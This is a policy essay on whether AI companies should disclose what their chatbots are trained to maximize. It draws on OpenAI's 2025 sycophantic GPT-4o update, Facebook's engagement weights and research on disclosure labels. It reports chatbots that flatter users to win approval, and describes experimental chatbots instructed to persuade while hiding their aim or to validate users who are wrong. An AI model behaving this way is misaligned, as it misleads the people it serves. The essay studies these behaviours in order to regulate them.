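The explanations also didn't convey how much OpenAI already relied on users' preferences. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, fills in some of this history. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way did little better on science and reasoning tests but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The sources are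 anonymous, and OpenAI says it has since changed its training so that user feedback doesn't count for too much.

### What OpenAI said it optimized for, and what it tracked

In its August 2025 statement of what it optimizes ChatGPT for, written after the April mistake, OpenAI played down time spent and clicks and said it had "changed how we use feedback". It was working on measuring long-term usefulness instead of just whether someone liked an answer in the moment. It justified watching return visits by saying that people come back to useful things.

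That last inference is doubtful because the flattering April version also brought people back more often, so a reader needs to know what OpenAI does with the number.

Later reporting gives part of the answer. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, internal dashboards showed GPT-4o's contribution to daily user counts, and OpenAI promoted those figures to staff in town-hall meetings. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google, in a memo that told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where the company should be. The Journal's reporters took this as an instruction to rely more on one-click feedback. They also reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive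 testing.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to lean that way. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reported that making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and that the company spent much of the rest of the year trying to raise it again without bringing back the old problems. (Its writer discloses a partner who works at Anthropic, a competitor.) OpenAI also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to another Journal report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

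None of this makes the August statement false, because a company can have a growth goal without using it to train or choose its models. "Better use" of a signal could also mean using it more cautiously. But the August statement was too vague for later events to disprove. It would have been easier to hold OpenAI to its answers to two narrower questions: whether return visits or user preferences affect training or the choice of version, and whether their influence has risen since the last release.

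### Facebook's public goal and private weights

Facebook had a similar episode seven years earlier. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed teams had a new goal, to help people have "more meaningful social interactions", and that users would probably spend less time on the site. The company said it would favor posts that started conversations, particularly between friends and family. It did not publish which interactions it would count as meaningful or how much each would count.

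The point values became public in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving Facebook. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a "significant" comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people were to each other. Before that adjustment, four significant comments outscored a hundred likes, and an angry comment could earn the full 30 points. The documents also described a motive that Facebook had publicized less, a decline in how much people interacted on the platform.

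Employees had warned about the results. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had shifted toward negative posts because those now reached more people. The Washington Post reported a month later, from the same collection of documents, that Facebook had at first counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, the same as other emoji reactions. Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. In 2020 the company cut the angry face's weight to zero.

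If Facebook had published the table of weights in 2018, a researcher without inside knowledge could have asked why an angry face was worth five likes. The question might have led Facebook to change the weight two years sooner, or Facebook might have ignored it. But the table alone wouldn't have been enough to show how the parties would respond, because somebody had to look at the posts to learn that.

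### Why a complete description of the reward is not enough

Suppose a chatbot company published everything: each part of the reward, the weights, the scales, β and the code. Readers would know which answers scored well in training, but not what the model had learned.

A company might reward a model only for correct answers to tax questions. If the user has already guessed right in 95 of every 100 training conversations, a model that always agrees with the user scores 95. A model that works out the tax itself and makes five mistakes gets the same score. After release, if users' guesses are wrong half the time, the agreeable model is right only half the time and the other is still right about 95 percent of the time, even though a perfect account of the reward would be the same for both.

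The reward itself contains a second gap, between users' approval and the score used in training. Asking people to rate every answer during training would be far too slow, so developers often train another model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the score. One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that the developer trains a model to share users' preferences and can then "max out the score". "User approval" therefore describes what the predictor is supposed to capture. If the predictor gives answers higher scores for sounding confident, even when they are no better, the chatbot will tend to learn to sound confident, and the published description will be no less accurate.

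Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues more broadly against relying on variables and weights. An innocent-looking variable can stand in for an objectionable one, and a suspicious-looking variable may be there for a good reason, as when a developer has to take race into account to correct for biased data. Similarly, "agreement with the user" could look bad on a list of a chatbot's reward components if the reader doesn't know that its weight is negative. Yoo wants developers to also disclose information about training data and testing, and to keep evaluating a system after release, because some behavior appears only when many people use it.

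People also change what they use a chatbot for, as OpenAI found when users began to bring ChatGPT their personal problems. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that put requests for life advice at about 15 percent of conversations. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that nearly half of those requests concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems, and that OpenAI's researchers warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice could inflame emotions. A disclosure rule should cover this kind of behavioral evidence, which the public has because an employee gave the document to a newspaper.

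A rule should also require companies to report the actual failure rates for the new version and the previous one, on the same test, because a percentage reduction doesn't show how common failures still are. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a 65 percent cut in the rate of responses that didn't fully comply with its guide to mental health conversations. That could mean a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad answer. Companies should also have to list the known problems they didn't test for, which for OpenAI in April 2025 would have included sycophancy.

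Disclosing the target helps outsiders decide what to test for, so behavioral evidence can't replace it. A regulator who knew that OpenAI had started rewarding its model for thumbs-up clicks would have had good reason to ask for a flattery test before the update went out.

### Who should see what

Companies usually say they keep this sort of information from the public because people would game the system and competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that either can be true. But a company that benefits from secrecy may give these reasons sincerely or strategically, and outsiders can't easily tell which. They would therefore let others rebut such claims. They also object to treating disclosure as all-or-nothing. For instance, regulators might see a system's code while the public sees its error rates.

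Their test for whether to demand more disclosure starts with how well a company's measure tracks what it is supposed to track, and whether its errors tend in one direction. They write mainly about decisions on people, such as loan applicants and job candidates, so the test needs some adapting for chatbots. For a chatbot, the measure could be thumbs-up ratings, which stand in for the quality of its answers. OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the errors do tend in one direction, and by this reasoning the company should have to disclose more about how it uses the ratings.

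The gaming objection is weaker for chatbots than for loans. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as strategic behavior that is bad for society and gets people results they don't merit. A loan applicant who knows the formula might make an application look stronger than it is. Somebody asking a chatbot about a strange mole has nothing to gain by fooling it. If they learn that it's tuned for users' approval, they can ask it to be blunt, which Cofone and Strandburg wouldn't count as gaming.

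Other people do have something to gain. A company could tailor its web pages to whatever a shopping assistant rewards, activists could organize thumbs-down campaigns against answers they dislike, and someone seeking instructions for a weapon would want to know exactly when the safety filter triggers. These are good reasons to withhold filter thresholds and methods for detecting fake ratings, but not to hide that ratings count, since anyone can see the thumbs-up button. Facebook's experience also suggests that secrecy gives limited protection. The political parties worked out what spread without seeing the points table, while outsiders who might have objected to the table didn't know it existed.

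The competition objection is stronger, but only for some of the information. A rival who learns that a company gives approval a weight of 0.3 can do little with the number without the scales and the predictors behind the scores. The complete recipe would help a rival more, because finding it may have taken hundreds of expensive experiments. Yoo notes that American law may also require the government to pay for trade secrets it passes on to others. Showing the recipe only to auditors and a regulator avoids most of this problem.

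Users' privacy is a third reason for limits, because the ratings are attached to real conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Publishing the training material would expose the people the disclosure rule is meant to protect.

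A workable division might look like this.

| Item | Widest audience | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the reward, in order of influence, and whether each raises or lowers the score | Public | – |
| Whether ratings, return visits or revenue help decide which version ships | Public | – |
| Behavior test results, with rates for the previous version | Public | Hold back some questions, so that companies can't train on them |
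| Access to past versions of the model, and summary A/B results | Vetted researchers | Misuse of withdrawn models; some commercial secrecy |
| Exact weights, scales and drift penalty | Auditors and regulator | Commercial secrecy |
| Models that predict ratings, and samples of rated conversations | Auditors and regulator, under supervision | Privacy and commercial secrecy |
| Safety filter thresholds | Auditors and regulator | Help to attackers |
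| Launch decisions, including objections from staff | Regulator | Staff may stop writing down their doubts |

The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers, whom a regulator or another trusted body has cleared to see restricted material, request data from the largest online platforms. For chatbots, the most useful thing to give them is probably a fixed copy of each version, because companies keep replacing the public model. With the March and April versions of GPT-4o, researchers could have measured how much of the flattery OpenAI removed when it went back to the earlier one. They would also have had time to act on the result, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in some form until it scheduled the model's retirement for February 13, 2026. At that point, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day, or about 100,000 people by the estimate in Fortune (2026).

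Auditors need the exact weights mainly so that they can confirm the public summary. How they would do that is a separate problem.

The disclosures in the regulator's column are less radical than they may look, because American officials can already demand such records once they suspect harm. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported on an investigation by a group of states in June 2026. The subpoena sought records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were behind it. The subpoena came nearly 14 months after the April update, whereas a regulator with a standing right to the launch records could have asked for them the week of the update.

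One risk of tiered disclosure is that companies will want to move everything into the confidential tiers, and an overworked regulator may let them. Under the EU's documentation duty, officials can already request optimization targets that users can't see. Drafters can reduce this risk by making publication the default and requiring companies to justify each item they withhold. Companies should also have to publish a list of the withheld items, so that journalists at least know what to ask about.

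When a lab discloses matters almost as much as to whom. OpenAI began withdrawing the April update within days, so an annual or even a quarterly report would have come too late to warn anyone. Labs need to publish the public items with the release. For the April update, "We now also reward answers that users rate well" would have been enough.

The duty also should not depend on whether the company thinks an update is important, since OpenAI thought this one was subtle. A rule could instead require a notice whenever a company adds a part to the reward, removes one or changes how the parts rank in influence. This rule would still miss some changes. In the café example, raising the weight on approval from 0.39 to 0.41 switches the winning answer from frank to flattering, even though helpfulness still has the larger weight. The rule would be more likely to catch that change if it also required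 a notice for any release in which behavior test results move by more than a set amount.

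## Predicting what users will do

Suppose a law had made OpenAI publish "We now also reward answers that users rate well" alongside its April 2025 update. To benefit, someone asking ChatGPT about a business plan would have had to see the notice, realize that the chatbot's praise might be less reliable, care, know of a better chatbot and switch to it. People drop out at every step, so the share who switch is the product of the shares who get through each one.

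No published experiment seems to have tested what users do when they learn what a developer trained its chatbot to maximize. A forecast has to be based on older disclosures about loans, food and restaurants, and on recent experiments with other kinds of AI notices.

### Seeing it

The best-known pessimists about disclosure are two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they attribute much of the failure to quantity. A single disclosure often contains more than anyone wants to read, and it competes with all the others a person sees that week. In a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that they overlook many cases in which disclosure does seem to work.

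Evidence on privacy policies supports the pessimists' account. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 percent missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

A short notice at the moment of choice works better, but many people still miss it. Since April 2022, food businesses in England with at least 250 employees have had to show calories where customers order. According to *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy*, 25.8 percent of adults surveyed in England that year noticed nutrition information when eating out, up from 19.7 percent the year before, and 13.5 percent used it. Smaller businesses are exempt, which may partly explain why these figures are low.

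A disclosure is better placed in the chat window than in a menu. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed some participants an "AI-generated" label before a conversation and a banner throughout it, and 97.8 percent of them remembered the label afterward. That figure is probably too high, since 29.5 percent of those who saw no label also reported seeing one. Participants in a paid study also see the banner only once, whereas a regular user would see it every day. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers about AI errors did little to reduce trust, and that those in a banner at the top of the page had the least effect. The researchers suspected "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a warning that is always there.

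Where a notice appears can matter even when its content stays the same. San Francisco already published restaurant hygiene scores when researchers worked with Yelp, the review site, to put them on restaurants' pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this cut customers' purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent. People would probably also take longer to start ignoring such an alert than a permanent banner.

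### Understanding it

People who do read a disclosure often misread it. In 2007 James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, economists at the FTC, gave 819 recent mortgage customers the paperwork for a loan and asked them questions they could answer by looking at it. With the standard forms of the time, about half couldn't correctly identify the loan amount. On average people got 61 percent of the questions right with the standard forms and 80 percent with a redesigned one. Better design clearly helps, but it didn't prevent mistakes even among people who had recently been through the process.

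In *This is Transparency to Me*, Luria (2022) worked with 30 casual social media users to sketch the reports they would want about recommendation algorithms. The participants asked for specific explanations with examples, such as "you are seeing this because you follow the cosmetic brand x", and disliked phrases like "to improve user experiences". They also wanted to know whether they could change anything. This design research didn't test whether such reports improve anyone's decisions, but it gives the drafter of a chatbot notice a reason to prefer "We train the model to get more thumbs-up clicks, which can make it too agreeable" to "We use feedback to improve quality".

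Users can understand a disclosure's wording and still not know how to use it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that to discount advice correctly, people need some idea of how the adviser's incentive affects it, and that without one they may ignore the disclosure.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Of the people using a search page that moved these books toward the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

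Some participants used the same persuasive chatbot but were warned that it would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those books. Of these people, 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than without the warning and labels. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one, so labels may do some good. Afterward the researchers asked people whether the chatbot had favored any products and, if so, which. Average accuracy was 17.9 percent without the labels and only 35.1 percent with them, even though the labels had shown the answer. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read "Sponsored" without concluding that the chatbot's advice was biased.

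### Caring about it

A reader can fully understand a conflict of interest and not mind it. In a survey cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, more than 90 percent of patients in cancer research trials worried little or not at all about researchers' financial ties to drug companies.

Telling people that they are reading or talking to a machine, the most common AI notice, seems to have almost no effect on how persuasive the machine is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, which moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. Nearly all of those who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no significant difference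 to how persuasive the argument was.

Some evidence points the other way. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human-written. But people can rate an argument as weak and still be swayed by it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in people's views directly.

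Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests both why the AI label fails and what might work better. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy and hide its aim of persuading them. A third got no notice, a third got the AI label, and a third got the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions: the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with both the label and the card.

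People had learned nothing new from the label, since 98 to 99 percent of every group knew they were talking to an AI. The card gave them new information and roughly halved how much the chatbot persuaded them. People who saw the card also argued back more, rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The support for penalties matters for AI rules generally, because an annoyed user can complain to a legislator without changing products.

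This is the best evidence that telling users what a chatbot is for can protect them. Disclosing a training target would probably protect them less. The card described a single conversation and named the position the chatbot would take, so readers knew in which direction to correct for its influence. A disclosure such as "We reward answers that users rate well" applies to every conversation, and users have to guess whether the target has affected the one they are having. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and they warn that the card's effect may fade as people get used to it.

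The closest experiment on this subject is less encouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. Some saw no banner, some saw a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI, and others saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For some of those who saw the warning, it added that such agreement has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

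Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them less keen to use it again. The effects were small. Intention to return fell by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large. Neither warning significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that the warnings didn't change the pleasant feeling of being understood, and that people tend to think this sort of bias affects other people but not themselves.

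Their paper's title slightly overstates the result. They decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, but their results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.2 in how right people felt. The warnings might therefore help a little. But if the pattern holds, disclosing a target that encourages flattery could lead some customers to leave while doing almost nothing for those who stay.

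*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a bigger change from an interface that showed people the manipulative tactics a chatbot had used on them. Their intended reliance on its advice fell by 0.52 standard deviations, and their opinion of its ethics and intentions fell by about 0.85. People's intentions are easier to change than their behavior, but showing them what a chatbot has just done seems more promising than warning them about what it might do. A company could hardly do this with a sentence about its reward signal. It would need something closer to a live check on each conversation.

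### Having somewhere better to go

Users will switch away from a flattering chatbot only if there is another they would like better, and the evidence suggests many would not prefer a less flattering one. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the two experiments on this question in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic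 model rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

So a notice that a chatbot aims for approval might even attract some people. But nobody in these experiments had read such a notice, and 45 percent of the 500 people preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them. Those people could use a disclosure to choose a chatbot, if at least one company could truthfully publish a target other than approval.

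Users could also keep their chatbot and get a second opinion. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to advice from someone with a conflict of interest when they also had advice from someone without one. This worked only when people knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. Someone who asks two chatbots the same question can easily get both answers together. But if both companies reward approval, the agreement between the two answers will look like confirmation.

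### Acting on it

Calorie labels give the clearest estimate of how much a simple, well-placed disclosure changes what people do. The 2025 Cochrane review *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food* combined 16 randomized studies with 9,850 participants. Labels reduced the calories people selected by 1.8 percent, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal, and the reviewers have high confidence in this figure. The reduction in what people ate may be larger, at 35 calories, but that evidence is weaker.

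England's law then allowed a national test. Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, followed the purchases of a panel of about 7,500 people, using small independent outlets in Scotland and Wales for comparison, and found no evidence that purchases changed. *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy* surveyed 6,578 customers leaving restaurants and cafés and also found no significant drop in calories, though customers were more likely to notice and use the labels and had a better idea of what they had bought.

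The English studies don't show that the law failed where the experiments had succeeded. People in England were buying about 2,350 calories a week away from home, so a fall of 1.8 percent would be roughly 42 calories. The estimate by Kalbus and colleagues ranges from a fall of 471 to a rise of 280. The customer surveys were more precise but don't rule out a fall of 11 calories per purchase. All three results are compatible with a very small effect. They also mostly concern customers' choices, but labels may have led restaurants to change their recipes too.

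### The restaurant grades

Supporters of disclosure usually point to a much bigger success, Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted for the grades, which took effect in January 1998. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the grades using inspection records, tax data and hospital admissions, and reported three effects.

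- Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. Some of this was probably leniency, because a suspicious number of restaurants began to score exactly 90, the minimum for an A.
- Customers responded. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterward, revenue rose by 5.7 percent for restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent for those with a B, and fell by 1 percent for those with a C.
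- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

The hospital figure became famous because it suggested that kitchens had really become cleaner. Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study came out in 2003. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that somebody had cited the study in 61 percent of the debates about grading they could identify. Fung, Graham and Weil built much of their case for well-designed disclosure on the same research. Others were doubtful, including Bubb, who asked in *TMI?* why grades seemed to prevent more illness in Los Angeles than elsewhere.

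Ho and colleagues found the answer while planning a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. They collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used 1995 to 1999, and added records of salmonella cases back to 1964. These showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck Southern California in the years before Los Angeles introduced grades, and was fading when it did. The outbreak apparently came from contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which had no grades.

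Jin and Leslie had estimated the effect of the grades by comparing two changes:

effect = (change in Los Angeles) − (change in the comparison area)

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and the northern part of the state had largely escaped the outbreak, so the recovery in Los Angeles looked like an effect of the grades. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, foodborne admissions had fallen by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17 percent, in both places, so the estimated effect of the grades was zero. They also ran Jin and Leslie's model on the other Southern California counties, as if those had introduced grades in 1998, and found an apparent benefit just as large.

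Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still found a marked decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but conceded that it was not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues found no significant spillovers, and cases in Orange County had started falling before any grades existed. The 20 percent figure is no longer sound evidence that disclosure works.

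The other two findings still stand, since Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine them. It is unknown whether the grades made anyone healthier, and that depends partly on whether the grades were accurate. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be reliable.

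For someone drafting a disclosure rule, what a restaurant hygiene grade describes matters as much as how simple it is. The grade describes conditions in the kitchen. Disclosing a reward signal would be more like posting the manager's bonus scheme, because it shows what was rewarded in training rather than how the model behaves. A measured rate of flattery, shown in the chat window next to the rates for competing products, would be much more like a hygiene grade.

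### How many people would switch?

An invented example shows how quickly the losses add up. Take a chatbot with 10 million users and suppose that:

- 20 percent see the notice (2 million people);
- 30 percent of those understand it (600,000);
- 50 percent of those have an alternative they find acceptable (300,000);
- 20 percent of those care enough to switch (60,000).

The share who switch is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent. OpenAI's internal goal in late 2025 was to raise daily users by 5 percent, about eight times as much.

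Because the four rates multiply, doubling any of them doubles the result. The designer should therefore work on whichever rate has the most room to rise.

| Change to the example | Share who switch | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 90 percent see the notice | 2.7% | 270,000 |
| 60 percent of those who see it understand it | 1.2% | 120,000 |
| 75 percent of those who understand it have an acceptable alternative | 0.9% | 90,000 |
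| 30 percent of those with an alternative switch | 0.9% | 90,000 |
| 90 percent see it and 60 percent of those understand it | 5.4% | 540,000 |

Visibility is the obvious place to start because a rule can easily move a notice from a website into the chat window, and the experiments suggest that most people will then see it, at least at first. Comprehension is harder to improve. The redesigned mortgage form raised correct answers by about a third, so expecting to double comprehension is optimistic. A disclosure rule has little influence over whether a good alternative exists or whether people dislike flattery enough to leave.

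However, the table probably overstates the gain from visibility, because people who find a notice buried on a website are likely to be the ones who care most. If the additional people who see it in the chat window switch at half the rate of those who find it on the website, the total is 1.65 percent instead of 2.7 percent. That is 165,000 people, still nearly three times the starting figure.

The estimate also leaves out people who stay but use the chatbot more carefully. In the original example, 600,000 people understand the notice, ten times as many as switch. If a quarter of them started checking medical advice elsewhere, that would be 150,000 people, and this could be the notice's most valuable effect. The sycophancy experiment gives some reason to doubt that understanding the notice would change people's behavior this much.

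### When a few attentive users are enough

Economists usually respond to figures like these by arguing that a company will change a product once it loses enough customers to make the change profitable, even if most customers stay. If the company can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it has to treat everyone well to keep the careful ones.

This works only if there are enough careful customers, and usually too few people read fine print. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement. Careful users must also outnumber the people the disclosed practice attracts. If flattery keeps 100,000 more people using the invented chatbot and the notice drives away 60,000, the company is still 40,000 users ahead. If the notice were in the chat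 window and widely understood, the company would lose 540,000, and dropping the flattery would be better for business.

Business buyers can change that calculation because each one pays so much more. Suppose 5 percent of the 60,000 people who leave were paying $20 a month. The company loses $720,000 a year, not counting advertising. A single hospital group that pays $30 a month for each of 5,000 staff brings in $1.8 million a year.

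The company knows who the hospital is, so it can write a system prompt that makes the hospital's assistant blunt and leave the consumer version unchanged. Business buyers protect everyone else only when the company finds separate versions too expensive to maintain, or when the problem is in the underlying model and a prompt can't fix it.

Parents are in a better position than most users to act on a notice about flattery, because they aren't the ones being flattered. They have power where a child's account needs their permission, but very little over a teenager with their own free account. A company could respond by changing the target for children's accounts alone, which would help the children but not adult users.

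## When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

Disclosing a chatbot's optimization target might change its advice as well as how users respond to it. In several experiments, human advisers stood to gain from giving advice that wasn't the best for the person they advised. Those who had to disclose this conflict of interest gave worse advice than those who kept it secret. But when advisers could avoid the conflict, disclosure improved their advice. AI companies have some conflicts they can avoid and others they can't.

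### Coins and houses

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known of these experiments. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University took part, some as estimators and the rest as advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, each holding between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggested value.

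Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. In one group, advisers were paid on the same terms, so they had no conflict. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Estimators in one of these groups were not told about this incentive. Those in the other were told in a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. Advisers also privately wrote down their own best guess, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could see how much they exaggerated.

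| Average | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated their private guesses, from $3.32 to $7.10. Estimators made larger errors and earned less, though the difference in earnings fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

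The jars, worth $18.16 on average, were an awkward test because almost everybody underestimated their value. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. With disclosure, the estimators' average guess was almost exactly right, but only because large overestimates and underestimates canceled out.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore repeated the test in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) with house prices, which people could judge better. In Cain's account, 261 people took part, and the estimators guessed what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for. The actual prices ranged from $175,000 to $200,384. Everyone saw a photograph, a map and a description of each house. Advisers also saw its tax valuation and what similar houses nearby had sold for. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and in the last two rounds both learned the price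 of the previous house. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote out by hand that they earned more if the estimate was high.

Conflicted advisers suggested prices that were on average $31,351 above their own private valuations when they kept the conflict secret and $51,562 above them when they disclosed it. Estimators sensibly discounted the advice more after disclosure, by about $25,600 instead of about $11,200. But the advice had risen by about $19,300, which was more than the extra discount of about $14,400. Disclosure reduced estimators' earnings from $1.37 to $0.87 a house, a statistically significant drop.

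### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners discount too little

The researchers proposed two reasons for the extra exaggeration. The first is moral licensing, or feeling freer to act in one's own interest after doing something that seems honest. An adviser who wants the money usually also feels some duty to the estimator, and holds back. After a disclosure, the adviser can think the estimator has had fair warning. The second is strategic exaggeration, or biasing advice further because the adviser expects the listener to discount it. An adviser who expects a buyer to knock $20,000 off any figure can add $20,000 to it.

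The evidence for moral licensing is stronger. Loewenstein and colleagues describe two follow-up studies from the 2011 paper. In one, people judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first. In the other, many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned theirs down because they thought listeners would ignore an obvious exaggeration. Loewenstein and colleagues also concede that strategic exaggeration isn't very logical, because a purely selfish adviser who could earn more by exaggerating further should have done so before the disclosure.

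Listeners discount too little partly because of anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, first showing each student a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted it too low. Others read that the suggestion was random, or saw the sort of vague warning that brokers print on their documents. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference, even when students knew which way the suggestion was wrong.

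### Trusting advice less and following it more

A disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which a "chooser" picked one of two dice to roll for prizes. In the first experiment, a roll of die A could win a $20 Amazon voucher, while the best prizes on die B were worth $5. In a pilot test, 98 percent of people preferred A. An adviser, who was a stranger to the chooser, handed over a written recommendation and a full list of the prizes, then watched the chooser decide. Advisers with a conflict of interest got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B.

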